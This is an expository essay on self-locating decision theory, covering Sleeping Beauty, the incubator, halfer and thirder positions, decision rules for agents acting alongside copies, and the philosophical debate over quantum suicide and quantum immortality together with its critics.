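# Self-Locating Decision Theory: How an Agent Should Choose When It Exists as Several Copies

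## The problem: one agent, several copies

Self-locating decision theory deals with agents who cannot tell which of several copies of themselves they are. In this report, a copy is any of several agents, or stages of one agent, that have the same evidence and reason in the same way. In ordinary decision theory, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of the act's payoffs weighted by those probabilities. This method makes an assumption about the agent that Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, identifies in the classical model of a random experiment: the observer exists before the experiment starts, and the observer's existence does not depend on its outcome.

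Suppose an agent wakes in a closed room. She knows that a machine tossed a fair coin before she existed. If the coin landed heads, the machine made only her. If it landed tails, the machine also made an exact duplicate, who is now waking in an identical room. An experimenter offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails, and she knows that any duplicate gets the same offer. Should she buy it?

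That depends in part on what she believes. If tails has probability 1/2, the ticket is worth 50 cents to her. If finding herself awake raises that probability to 2/3, the ticket is worth about 67 cents. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know every fact about the experiment, but no description of the world would tell her which of the two rooms was hers. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* takes from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and may still fail to realise that either has anything to do with him.

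It also matters whether her choice determines the duplicate's. She and any duplicate reason the same way from the same evidence, so if she buys, the duplicate buys too. But nothing she does in her room affects the other room.

She may or may not care what the other copy receives. If the coin landed tails and both buy, they make 80 cents together, but she receives only 40. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that a person about to lose her memory of Monday might not give up a chocolate that day to have three on Tuesday. Identical agents may even want different outcomes, as when two copies each want everything for themselves. Armstrong compares such agents to two nationalists who live in different countries and share the creed "my country right or wrong".

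### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the debate about belief has centered on one puzzle, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) introduced to philosophers. The name came from Robert Stalnaker, who had met similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the now-standard version, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty on Sunday, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. Whatever the result, they wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should her credence (degree of belief) be that the coin landed heads?

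Elga began with two quick answers to what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes. One is 1/2, because she already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake, so she has learned nothing. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Barlow notes that over a long run of weekly experiments, heads comes up in half of the weeks, but only a third of the awakenings fall in those weeks. Both frequencies are correct, so it is hard to say which one Beauty's credence should match.

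The room with the ticket is a case of the incubator, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2002 book, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A machine creates one agent on heads and two identical agents on tails, in separate rooms. (Bostrom's version creates two people on heads and one on tails; the figures below use the reverse.) Beauty's Monday and Tuesday awakenings are successive instances, copies that exist one after another without memory of each other, whereas the incubator's copies exist at the same time. The incubator also has no original sleeper who cared beforehand how all the copies would fare. Armstrong treats Sleeping Beauty and the incubator as variants of one problem that differ in how much the copies care about each other.

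### Halfers and thirders

Two principles generalize the quick answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, then reasons as if she were randomly drawn from the observers in her reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of beings she should count herself among. For Beauty, it can be all her awakenings in the experiment.

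The coin is fair, so heads and tails keep 1/2 each. On heads there is only a Monday awakening, so given heads it is certainly Monday. On tails there are two awakenings with nothing to tell them apart, so given tails the probability of Monday is 1/2. Therefore

P(Monday) = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4,

which leaves 1/4 for Tuesday. Those who hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 are halfers.

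Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as if she were a random draw from all possible observers, which raises the probability of worlds with more observers like her. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Each occurs in a world with an ordinary probability of 1/2, so SIA gives them equal probabilities of 1/3. One situation includes heads and two fall on Monday, so P(heads) = 1/3 and P(Monday) = 2/3. People who accept 1/3 for heads are called thirders. Bostrom used the name SIA for a supplement to SSA, but Armstrong follows the more common usage, in which SIA means the two combined.

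Elga reached the thirder figures in two steps, without a principle about possible observers. First, if Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday must be as likely as tails-and-Tuesday. Second, the researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well toss the coin after that waking. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would be waiting for the toss of a fair coin, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Monday, and each of the three situations has a probability of 1/3.

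Halfers must reject some step of this argument, and they usually reject the claim about the untossed coin. On the SSA figures, learning that it is Monday raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed, which is an awkward thing to believe about a fair coin. Barlow distinguishes standard halfers, who accept the 2/3, from double halfers, who keep 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns the day but must redefine conditional probability to do so.

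Thirders must also explain why Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has received no evidence that rules out any possible world. Elga accepted this change. In his view, a perfectly rational agent can change her credence in this way because, on waking, she comes to treat her own place in time as relevant to how the coin landed. In cosmology, thirder reasoning also tends to favour a theory just because it predicts more observers, which many people find harder to accept than any conclusion about Beauty.

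The disagreement continues. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejected both answers and proposed a hybrid, and others think the question is ambiguous or badly posed. Barlow cites a review by Winkler that suggests most philosophers are thirders, though the published papers don't give that impression.

Reference classes cause no trouble when the number of observers is fixed. Bostrom imagines a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 percent confident that his own cell is blue, and most people agree. The trouble starts when the number of observers depends on the fact in doubt. Suppose the incubator's agent learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin fell. If tails puts a second person in Room 2, then given tails she had only an even chance of being in Room 1, and under SSA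 her credence in heads rises to 2/3. If tails instead puts a rock in Room 2, her credence stays at 1/2, because rocks are clearly outside the reference class and she could never have found herself there. Bostrom's chapter leaves open whether the class includes a gifted chimpanzee, or a person who knows nothing of the experiment, yet under SSA the probability of heads depends on the answer. Under SIA her credence in heads is 1/2 whatever Room 2 contains, and Armstrong observes that SIA gives the same results for every reference class wide enough to include all the situations the observer might be in.

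### Choosing alongside a copy

Once the agent has settled what to believe, she still needs a rule for choosing how to act, and two well-known rules give different answers when a copy is making the same choice. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a convenient version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two people who each do better by a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Two prisoners, held apart, may each take a thousand dollars from a transparent box or decline it. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for doing so, but the other receives a million. Suppose the two are exact copies, a case Lewis credits to Robert Nozick's discussion of twins, and each wants money only for himself. Each prisoner's own winnings are then as follows:

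| | Copy declines | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner declines** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Prisoner takes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the choices of other copies. Whatever the copy does, the prisoner gets a thousand dollars more by taking the money. So he takes it, as does his copy, and each leaves with a thousand. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about the choices of other copies. If the prisoner declines, he can be sure that his copy declines too, so he expects a million from declining and a thousand from taking the money, and declines.

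The two prisoners do not have to be exactly alike. If p is the probability that the other prisoner makes the same choice, whichever it is, declining is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Declining is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005, a threshold that Lewis derived and thought strikingly low.

Lewis would have taken the thousand no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because each gets his million or fails to get it regardless of what he does. Leslie (1991) found the opposing considerations overwhelming. He imagined a double in the other half of a universe who throws a stone whenever he does, so he could kill a bird there by throwing a stone suitably here. He called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it was not true causation, but he held that it was just as good for making sure things get done. The two sides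 can therefore agree on every physical fact, and on how confident to be that the copies will match, and still disagree about whether the match gives either prisoner a reason to decline the thousand.

An agent who cares about the other prisoner may choose differently, but that does not settle this dispute. Declining causes the other prisoner to receive a million dollars, so a follower of CDT who valued that prisoner's dollars at more than a thousandth of his own would also decline. He would not need to consider what his choice revealed about the other prisoner's choice.

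The choice of rule also complicates any attempt to find out what Beauty should believe by looking at how she should bet. Armstrong points out that a follower of EDT who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a follower of CDT who uses SIA, so nobody can read either half of the pair off her conduct. The author of *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) saw an opportunity here: variants of the Sleeping Beauty problem might help to decide between CDT and EDT. (A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss.)

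### Judging the plan in advance

Another approach is to evaluate the policies, or rules of action, that the agent could follow by their expected value before she is copied, put to sleep or told anything. The policy with the highest expected value at that point is the ex ante optimal policy. A policy covers every copy because copies with the same evidence and reasoning carry out the same rule.

In the prisoners' case, each copy gets a thousand dollars if the policy is to take and a million if the policy is to decline. If a follower of CDT had to choose the policy before the copying, and cared how the copies would fare, she would choose to decline, because her decision would cause what both copies do. After the copying, each selfish copy who reasons causally would rather take the thousand. CDT therefore leads to different choices before and after the copying, although nobody has learned anything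 surprising in between.

Beauty can plan for herself on Sunday, when Armstrong allows her to commit her Monday and Tuesday selves to a course of action. On Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the promise. In the incubator case nobody exists beforehand, so an imagined outsider has to make the advance judgement, using the coin's ordinary probabilities.

The outsider needs no self-locating beliefs, but he does need a way to combine the outcomes for different copies. The policy of buying the 60-cent ticket loses 60 cents on heads and earns 40 cents for each of two agents on tails. If he sums over the agents, the policy is worth (1/2 × −60) + (1/2 × 80) = 10 cents, and he favours it. If he averages over the agents in each world, it is worth (1/2 × −60) + (1/2 × 40) = −10 cents, and he does not. The two results differ only because he combines the outcomes differently,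 since the coin's probabilities are the same in both. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only ordinary probabilities, the linked decisions of copies, and their preferences.

### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics may supply another kind of copy. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which dates back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in a different world, or branch, and the observer has a successor in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026) expresses the state of the universe as a sum of terms, one for each branch, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. The squared size of the amplitude is the branch weight. The weights add up to 1, and each equals the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives to that outcome.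 A measurement with ordinary probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 therefore leaves two successors on branches of unequal weight, though neither can feel the difference. Why anyone should treat these weights as probabilities when making choices is disputed, since the observer knows beforehand that both outcomes will occur. The physicist Lev Vaidman found a place for uncertainty after the measurement. In his example, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and his assistants carry him to room A or room B according to the outcome. When he wakes, before he opens his eyes, he can sensibly ask which room he is in. Even then, he needs a further postulate to answer with the branch weights. The encyclopedia entry pairs that postulate with a principle about conduct, that we care about our successors' worlds in proportion to their weights. The argument over quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which the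 observer has living successors on only some of the branches, is largely about whether she may ignore the other branches.

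## Quantum suicide: the argument and its critics, 1971 to 2015

In the quantum-suicide thought experiment, an observer's life depends on a quantum measurement. A few physicists and philosophers have concluded that, if every outcome occurs, she should expect to live. Many prominent defenders of the many-worlds interpretation reject that conclusion. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre granted that such survival might be real, but warned that it would be "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let the idea guide anyone's actions. The argument draws on an older discussion of what counts as surviving when one person becomes two.

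### One person becomes two

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) asked whether a man would survive an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins had imagined. Surgeons divide the man's brain and put each half in a new body. Both of the people who wake have his character and seem to remember his life.

Parfit considered three answers and raised an objection to each. The first is that the man has not survived. But people have lived on after losing half of their brains, so he would presumably have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could turn survival into death. The second is that he has survived as just one of the two people. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. The third is that he has survived as both. But he can't be identical with both,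 because they are two different people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met.

Parfit kept the third answer but stopped describing it in terms of identity. In his view, the man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. That relation is mostly psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links the stages of a life. A person can have this continuity with two later people, even though he can be identical to only one. Parfit thought that regarding the operation as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled your years of life as death. The only difference is that after the operation the extra years run side by side. He also held that most of the relations that matter in survival come in degrees, although identity is all or nothing.

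David Lewis agreed that continuity is what matters, but he wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters too. On his account, two persons existed all along, sharing one body and every thought until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945. His more serious objection concerns a case in which one of the two persons dies soon after the operation and the other lives for decades. Before the operation, the short-lived person is continuous with someone who will be alive decades later, but that someone is the other person. The short-lived person therefore has what matters if continuity is what matters, but not if identity is.

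Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that the objection credits the short-lived person with a wish he could not have had. Before the operation the two persons share every thought, so neither can wish for only his own survival. If they know about the operation, they can wish only in the plural. The weak plural wish is that at least one of them survives, and the strong one is that both do. Lewis thought the weak wish was closer to what people want when they want to survive. The strong wish is unfulfilled for both persons, he argued, yet the long-lived one clearly gets what matters. He also described an insurance scheme, adapted from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company periodically records the customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone this scheme would satisfy has mainly the weak wish.

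An observer who has only the weak wish seems to have no reason to object to a measurement that kills her on one branch and spares her on another. Parfit's reasoning supports a similar conclusion, because he assumed that a man survives if surgeons transplant half of his brain and destroy the rest. But neither philosopher was discussing quantum mechanics in these papers, and their examples did not raise the question of whether a successor on a branch of tiny weight is as good as one on a branch of large weight.

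### The argument and its premises

The physicist Euan Squires described the idea in a 1986 book, *The Mystery of the Quantum World*, and Hans Moravec published it independently in 1987. Squires imagined a game of quantum "Russian roulette", in which a measurement either kills the player instantly or spares her. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent preprint, reconstructs his argument that, because nobody can observe her own instant death, the player can only observe that she has survived, so for her the probability of survival is 1. Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to death from any cause. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, wrote that Everett believed in it, possibly as early as 1957, but did not publicise it. Everett's biographer Peter Byrne thought it unlikely that Everett believed in it.

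The best-known version comes from Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. He asked whether any experiment with current technology could distinguish the many-worlds interpretation from the Copenhagen interpretation, in which a measurement collapses the quantum state to a single outcome. Physicists on both sides calculate probabilities with the same recipe and predict the same results, and Tegmark could think of only one exception. In his thought experiment, a device measures a particle that has two outcomes of equal weight. On "up" the device only clicks. On "down" it kills the experimenter before she can perceive anything. If no collapse occurs, the state after one round is

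(1/√2) × (|up⟩|alive⟩ + |down⟩|dead⟩),

which describes two branches with a weight of 1/2 each. A second round divides the living branch again and leaves her alive on a weight of 1/4. After n rounds, the weight of the branch on which she lives is (1/2)ⁿ, and after ten rounds it is 1/1,024.

In a single world, 1/1,024 is her chance of being alive at the end, and she should expect to hear a click or two at most before she dies. But if there are many worlds, some successor of hers will certainly have heard ten clicks. Tegmark concluded that she was 100 percent certain to hear a click in every round. He also noted that on almost every branch her assistant would see that she had died.

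The argument has four premises:

1. Every outcome of the measurement occurs, so one branch contains a living successor of the experimenter and the other does not.
2. Her relation to a living successor contains what matters in ordinary survival.
3. Death comes at once, so she has no experiences on the other branch.
4. In deciding what to expect, she should leave out every branch on which she has no experiences, and rescale the weights of the remaining branches so that they add up to 1.

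Given these premises, she should be certain that she will survive. After ten rounds, the only branch left in the calculation has a weight of 1/1,024, and dividing that number by itself gives 1. The result would be the same after a thousand rounds, or if the device spared her on one branch in a million.

The argument depends on the rescaling in the last premise. Most of the critics below accept the first premise, the many-worlds interpretation. Rescaling is harmless once the measurement is over, because a survivor who knows that she is alive should give probability 1 to being alive. The dispute is about whether the experimenter may rescale beforehand. The physicist David Deutsch, who accepts many worlds, pointed out that this way of applying probabilities, unlike the usual way, does not follow from quantum theory. It needs the extra assumption that a decision-maker should ignore the histories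 in which she is absent, which Deutsch guessed was false.

Being certain to survive would not give her a reason to take part unless she cared only about what her successors experience, and not about the people who mourn her on the other branches.

In *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP*, a joke paper dated 1 April, Baumann and Rolandi (2026) apply the rescaling to hard computational problems. Their method is to guess a solution at random and destroy every observer in the universe on the branches where the guess is wrong, so that the remaining observers always find the answer quickly. They conclude that this saves running time only by causing an enormous number of deaths.

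### Why ordinary deaths don't fit

After popular articles about the thought experiment brought Tegmark many letters, he posted a cautionary note on his website, which Bruce (2004) quotes in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*. The note gives three conditions for the argument to apply. The random process must be quantum, so that the experimenter really enters a superposition of being dead and alive. She must die, or at least lose consciousness, before she can become aware of the outcome. The device must also be virtually certain to kill her rather than injure her. Tegmark added that most accidents and common causes of death clearly do not meet all three conditions.

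The first condition may exclude less than it seems to. Bruce objected that chaotic processes quickly amplify quantum differences to a visible scale, so the outcome of almost any fair source of randomness, such as a drum of tumbling lottery balls, soon depends on quantum events.

The condition about timing excludes far more. If there is a delay, one of the successors knows the result and waits to die, so the experimenter has an experience to fear on the fatal branch. Most deaths also take time and involve a gradual loss of consciousness. Tegmark told Bruce that he could not experience a world from which he was wholly absent, but could fade into one in which his thinking had slowed and his memory was failing. David Wallace, a philosopher who defends the many-worlds interpretation, made a similar point about the brain. Consciousness presumably belongs to a large group of neurons, so half of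 a brain could remain conscious after an accident destroyed the other half, and a smaller group of neurons could remain conscious after that. Consciousness might never end suddenly, but it could dwindle until practically nothing remained.

These replies use Parfit's point that what matters in survival can come in degrees. If it does, a guarantee that some successor will exist is worth very little, because that successor could have almost none of the experimenter's memories or awareness.

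The condition about injury matters because rescaling magnifies small risks. Bruce considered an arrangement that kills a person unless an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million occurs, but that fails 1 percent of the time and leaves her injured. The branches on which she survives injured then outweigh those on which she survives unharmed by a million to one (0.01 to 0.00000001). Someone who accepted every premise of the argument should therefore expect to survive with severe injuries.

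### David Lewis's "terrifying corollary"

David Lewis reached a much darker conclusion from the same premises in a June 2001 lecture in Canberra, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" The lecture was published in 2004, after his death. Its title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a quantum event may or may not kill a cat in a closed box.

Lewis asked what an observer should expect if quantum states never collapse. He called the branches' weights "intensities" and considered the rule that she should divide her expectations among her future experiences in proportion to their intensities. For ordinary measurements, this rule gives the usual probabilities. When a measurement decides between life and death, however, Lewis thought it a mistake to expect both outcomes in proportion to their intensities, because there is no such thing as experiencing death. He wrote that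 the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all" (quoted in the blog post *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). On this view, Schrödinger's cat should disregard the branches on which it dies, divide its expectations among the rest, and be confident of surviving. A University of Manchester page on Lewis and science fiction adds that, on this reasoning, surviving branches are good enough to count as survival. They would also satisfy the weak wish Lewis had described in 1983.

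He then extended the reasoning to every cause of death. All causes of death are ultimately quantum-mechanical, so however grave the danger, the person survives on some branches of tiny weight. Bruce gives the example of someone in the path of a truck. The random motion of air molecules might push her aside at the last moment, and although the odds against this might be around 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, it is physically possible. If only the branches on which she lives count, she should expect to survive the truck and every later danger, forever. Lewis called this conclusion a "terrifying corollary".

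It is terrifying because the guarantee doesn't extend to health. Branches where she barely escapes death carry far more of the surviving weight than branches where she escapes unhurt. Suppose an accident leaves her alive on a thousandth of the total weight, and badly injured on nine-tenths of that thousandth. After rescaling, she should expect certain survival and a 90 percent probability of severe injury. She carries her injuries into the next danger, and the damage adds up. Lewis told his audience to expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He compared the result to the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but cannot die.

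Lewis did not believe this would happen. He thought no-collapse theories had problems with probability that could not be fixed, and he tentatively favoured a theory in which quantum states do collapse. His dread of the corollary gave him a reason to wish that the no-collapse view was false, but he did not treat it as evidence against the view.

The philosopher István Aranyosi, writing in *Ratio*, granted all of Lewis's assumptions but denied that they led to the endless decline Lewis feared. He was confident that two other futures together outweighed it, though he could not tell which of the two had more weight. In one, which he called the comforting corollary, a person should expect never to become very ill. In the other, she lives forever but is unconscious for nearly all of that time, with extremely brief moments of awareness that she does not remember afterwards.

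In a seminar that Bruce attended, Deutsch gave a reason to expect something like the more comfortable future. He said that on most of the branches where he lived to a very great age, he would owe his long life to medical advances and would be in reasonable health. A few unlikely medical discoveries are much more probable than the molecules in a dying body happening, second after second, to move in ways that keep it alive. Bruce was not entirely reassured, because healthy futures on other branches would not help him once a truck had hit him. Under Lewis's rule, what a person should expect therefore depends on whether she asks before or after such an accident. Before it, healthy lives may make up most of the weight of the branches on which she reaches a great age. After it, the healthy branches have already separated from hers, and she must divide her expectations among whatever successors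 she still has. Aranyosi's second future helps more at that point, because it allows for a broken body that is rarely conscious.

### Expecting what will happen

The most detailed attack on rescaling was a response to a 2000 argument by another philosopher named Lewis, Peter J. Lewis. He asked readers to imagine being invited to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, with a 50 percent chance of dying. Refusing would risk a punishment that was pretty bad but not life-threatening. He argued that a believer in many minds, a relative of the many-worlds interpretation, should get into the box, because her only successor would be unharmed. He took this as an objection to the many-minds theory.

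Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, replied that the advice depends on a premise that nobody has to accept. Peter Lewis assumed that the agent should weigh good and bad results only for the successors she will have. She could instead weigh good and bad outcomes whether or not she has a successor to experience them. To see the difference, let emerging unharmed be worth 100, death 0, and refusal, with its risk of punishment, 80:

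| | Get into the box | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Count only branches with a living successor** | 100 | 80 |
| **Count every branch by its weight** | 50 | 80 |

An agent who counts every branch reasons exactly as she would in a single world, although she believes that both outcomes will occur.

Papineau considered three reasons for ignoring the fatal branch. The first is that if only experiences have value, an outcome the agent doesn't experience seems to count for nothing. Papineau doubted that only experiences matter, since a person could intelligibly care whether her secret garden flourished after her death, even if nobody would ever see it. But even if only experiences did matter, an outcome without them would still be worse than one with good experiences, and expected value depends only on such comparisons. His last objection to this reason, which seems the most damaging, is that the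 person in the box will also either emerge unharmed or experience nothing more if there is only one world. If outcomes without experience were left out of the calculation, everyone should already ignore the risk of sudden death, whatever the truth about quantum mechanics.

The next reason concerns probability. Peter Lewis held that the relevant probabilities are relative to an observer, and that an observer with successors for only some of the outcomes should rescale the probabilities of those outcomes to add up to 1. Papineau called this "premature renormalization". In his view, an agent's confidence should match the objective probabilities on her own branch when she decides. Before she enters the box, her probability of emerging is 50 percent. A successor who has emerged can put it at 100 percent, since she is on a more specific branch, but her certainty gives the agent no reason to be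 certain in advance.

The last reason is that there may be no branch on which the agent is dead, which would leave her nothing to weigh. Some versions of the many-minds theory need conscious minds to divide the quantum state into recognisable branches, and on these versions a branch might not exist without a mind. Papineau conceded that the conclusion might follow on such a view. But Peter Lewis had also aimed his argument at versions in which physical processes separate the branches, and in those a branch can exist with nobody on it. Even on the mind-dependent view, the branch on which the agent dies could in practice exist because of other people's experiences. It would fail to exist only if everyone died, and Papineau observed that a theory would be hardly reassuring if it treated the destruction of all sentient life as harmless.

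Papineau gave David Lewis the same answer in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004). Lewis's rule covered only how an agent should distribute her expectations among future experiences. Papineau saw no reason not to extend it to everything that will happen, experienced or not. An agent facing an even gamble between life and death should then expect a branch on which she dies as much as one on which she lives. Lewis had also complained that no-collapse theorists could not use the familiar rule that expectations should match chances to justify their own rule about intensities. Papineau answered that the rule about intensities replaces the rule about chances, which nobody has justified either.

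*Expecting Immortality* suggests that a person can expect a future without experiences in a negative sense, by not positively expecting any further experience. If someone splits like an amoeba and one of the two resulting people dies before waking, she can look forward to the survivor's life and have nothing to look forward to on the other side. David Lewis was right that she cannot anticipate what it feels like to be dead, but it doesn't follow that she should transfer all her expectation to the survivor.

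The physicist Lev Vaidman reached the same practical conclusion from the weights of the branches. In a 2001 paper on probability and many worlds, he wrote that the large weights of the worlds with dead successors were a good reason to refuse the gamble. His account of probability relies on an observer who, like his experimenter with the sleeping pill, can wonder which branch she is on. An instantly fatal outcome leaves nobody on that branch to wonder. Vaidman admitted this made the probability rule harder to establish for such cases, but he thought that once the rule was justified in a wide range of other situations, it was natural to apply it to every case.

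A believer in rescaling can object that this extension assumes what is in dispute, since death might be the one exception to the rule. But Vaidman's argument shows that the exception needs a separate justification. The agent's choice also depends on how she combines her successors' interests, because averaging over the living ones ignores the branches in which she dies, while adding up their interests takes those branches into account. Hilary Greaves later interpreted the weights as a measure of how much to care about each branch.

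In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), Wallace argued that consistency requires an agent who prefers certain life to certain death also to prefer living on the high-weight branches and dying on the low-weight ones to the reverse. This argument is part of his broader attempt to derive the usual quantum probabilities from axioms of rational choice. Suppose that one device spares the experimenter on 99 percent of the weight and another on 1 percent. If she rescales the weights to count only the branches where she survives, both devices guarantee her survival, so she has no reason to prefer the first, which most people would find absurd.

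Rescaling also fails when she survives on no branch. If she survives on a trillionth of the weight, she divides a trillionth by itself and gets certain survival. If she survives nowhere, she has to divide zero by zero, and the rule gives no answer. Since she prefers certain life to certain death, losing that last trillionth must turn the best prospect into the worst. An agent who counts every branch by its weight would value the two prospects almost equally. The jump does not prove that rescaling is incoherent, because someone who cares only that at least one successor survives, which is David Lewis's weak wish, could accept it.

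Wallace wrote that the reasons for expecting survival "do not really withstand close inspection", but conceded that his objections fell short of "a knock-down refutation" because death is philosophically complicated. Anyone who thinks that death differs in kind from other bad outcomes can reject the comparisons between branches that his argument depends on.

### Delays and distinct people

The philosopher Charles Sebens attacked the premise that death comes at once. He granted that expecting to survive is somewhat plausible if death is immediate on every branch but one. But if there is any delay, several copies of the experimenter briefly exist, effectively cut off from one another, and each could ask how likely she is to be the only one who lives. Sebens saw no reason why rationality should compel a copy to be as optimistic as possible. With two branches of equal weight, ordinary quantum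 probability would give each copy an even chance of survival.

Sebens argued that the copies do not need time to think during the interval, because a survivor could later consider what credence she should have had then, however brief it was. His objection applies even if Tegmark's timing condition is met, which requires only that the experimenter die before she can perceive the result. In Tegmark's device, the measurement must occur before it can trigger whatever follows, so an interval always separates the branching from the death. On Sebens's view, Tegmark's example therefore fails to establish certain survival.

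*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses only cases without such a delay, and its example is vacuum decay. Physicists have known since the 1970s that the laws of physics on which life depends may belong to an unstable state of space, which a random quantum event could replace with a more stable one. The change would expand at the speed of light and destroy everyone in its path without warning. Whether this case lacks a delay depends on how branching works. If the whole universe divides when the change begins, a distant observer has a doomed copy until the change arrives. If branching is local and spreads outward from the event, as Papineau described it in a note to his paper, she divides only when the change reaches her.

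The physicist Sean Carroll attacked the premise about survival. In his view, branching creates distinct people who do not share experiences or rewards. The agent cannot treat only some of her future selves as really her and disregard the others. A quantum gamble kills some of these people, and Carroll thought this was as objectionable as it would be in a single world.

Carroll and Parfit can agree that the two successors are different people. They reach different conclusions because Parfit asked only whether the original person has lost what matters if one successor lives, and he thought that one was enough. Carroll also asks what happens to the other successor, whose life has its own value. His objection is strongest in the situations Sebens described, in which the other successor exists for at least a moment and then dies. If death coincides with the branching, there was never a separate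 person on the fatal branch to lose her life, and Carroll has to object to the absence of a person who would otherwise have existed.

*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) also looks for the mistake in ideas about persons. It treats David Lewis's fear of endless decline as a problem of individuation (deciding which stages on which branches belong to one person). It combines Lewis's view that people are made of stages in time with Robert Nozick's theory that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if nobody else continues the earlier person more closely.

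### What a survivor could conclude

Tegmark had proposed the thought experiment as a test of many worlds. Whether it works as a test is a separate question from whether to take the gamble. Suppose the experimenter initially gives equal credence to collapse and many worlds, then hears ten clicks. If her survival was certain given many worlds and had a 1/1,024 chance given collapse, her credence in many worlds should rise from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent. Tegmark described this result as ruling out collapse at a confidence level of 99.9 percent.

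Her assistant cannot draw this conclusion. Under either theory, the outcome in which he sees her survive had a weight or chance of 1/1,024, so her survival gives him no reason to change his mind. After the same ten clicks, she would be almost certain of many worlds while he remained undecided. Tegmark called it perhaps the greatest irony of quantum mechanics that she could convince herself but nobody else. Peter Lewis suggested that the theory could not be publicly tested, though Papineau found his argument inconclusive. Papineau thought that the advice to defy death, if it really followed from the theory, would count against it in another way. Humans presumably evolved their fear of death because it served their ancestors' interests, and a theory loses credibility if it implies that those ancestors would have done much better without that fear.

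According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Papineau argued in his 2004 article that even the survivor has no evidence for many worlds. She knows that somebody survived, which many worlds guaranteed. But she also knows that she is the survivor, which was no more likely given many worlds than given collapse. She must take account of everything she has learned, so her credence in many worlds should not change.

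This reply resembles the philosopher Roger White's well-known objection to using many universes to explain why the constants of physics permit life. White objects that other universes may make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for explanations that appeal to many universes, and the preprint contends that rejecting the survivor's inference commits them to rejecting those explanations too. They could answer that the experimenter knew she existed before the gamble, whereas nobody existed to observe the universe before its constants were fixed. The preprint responds that this answer depends on a strong view of personal identity.

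If David Lewis was right about fission, two people shared the experimenter's body before the measurement, and the survivor learns that she was the one with the longer life, which Papineau can call unlikely. If Parfit was right, there was no further fact about which person she was. After the measurement, "I" can refer only to the survivor, so in learning that she survived, she learns only that there is a survivor. The preprint concludes that followers of Parfit who reject quantum immortality must either accept facts about identity or value that they would rather avoid, or admit that the question has no objective answer. It considers their rejection tenable despite this difficulty, and allows that philosophers who already accept such facts may face no difficulty at all.

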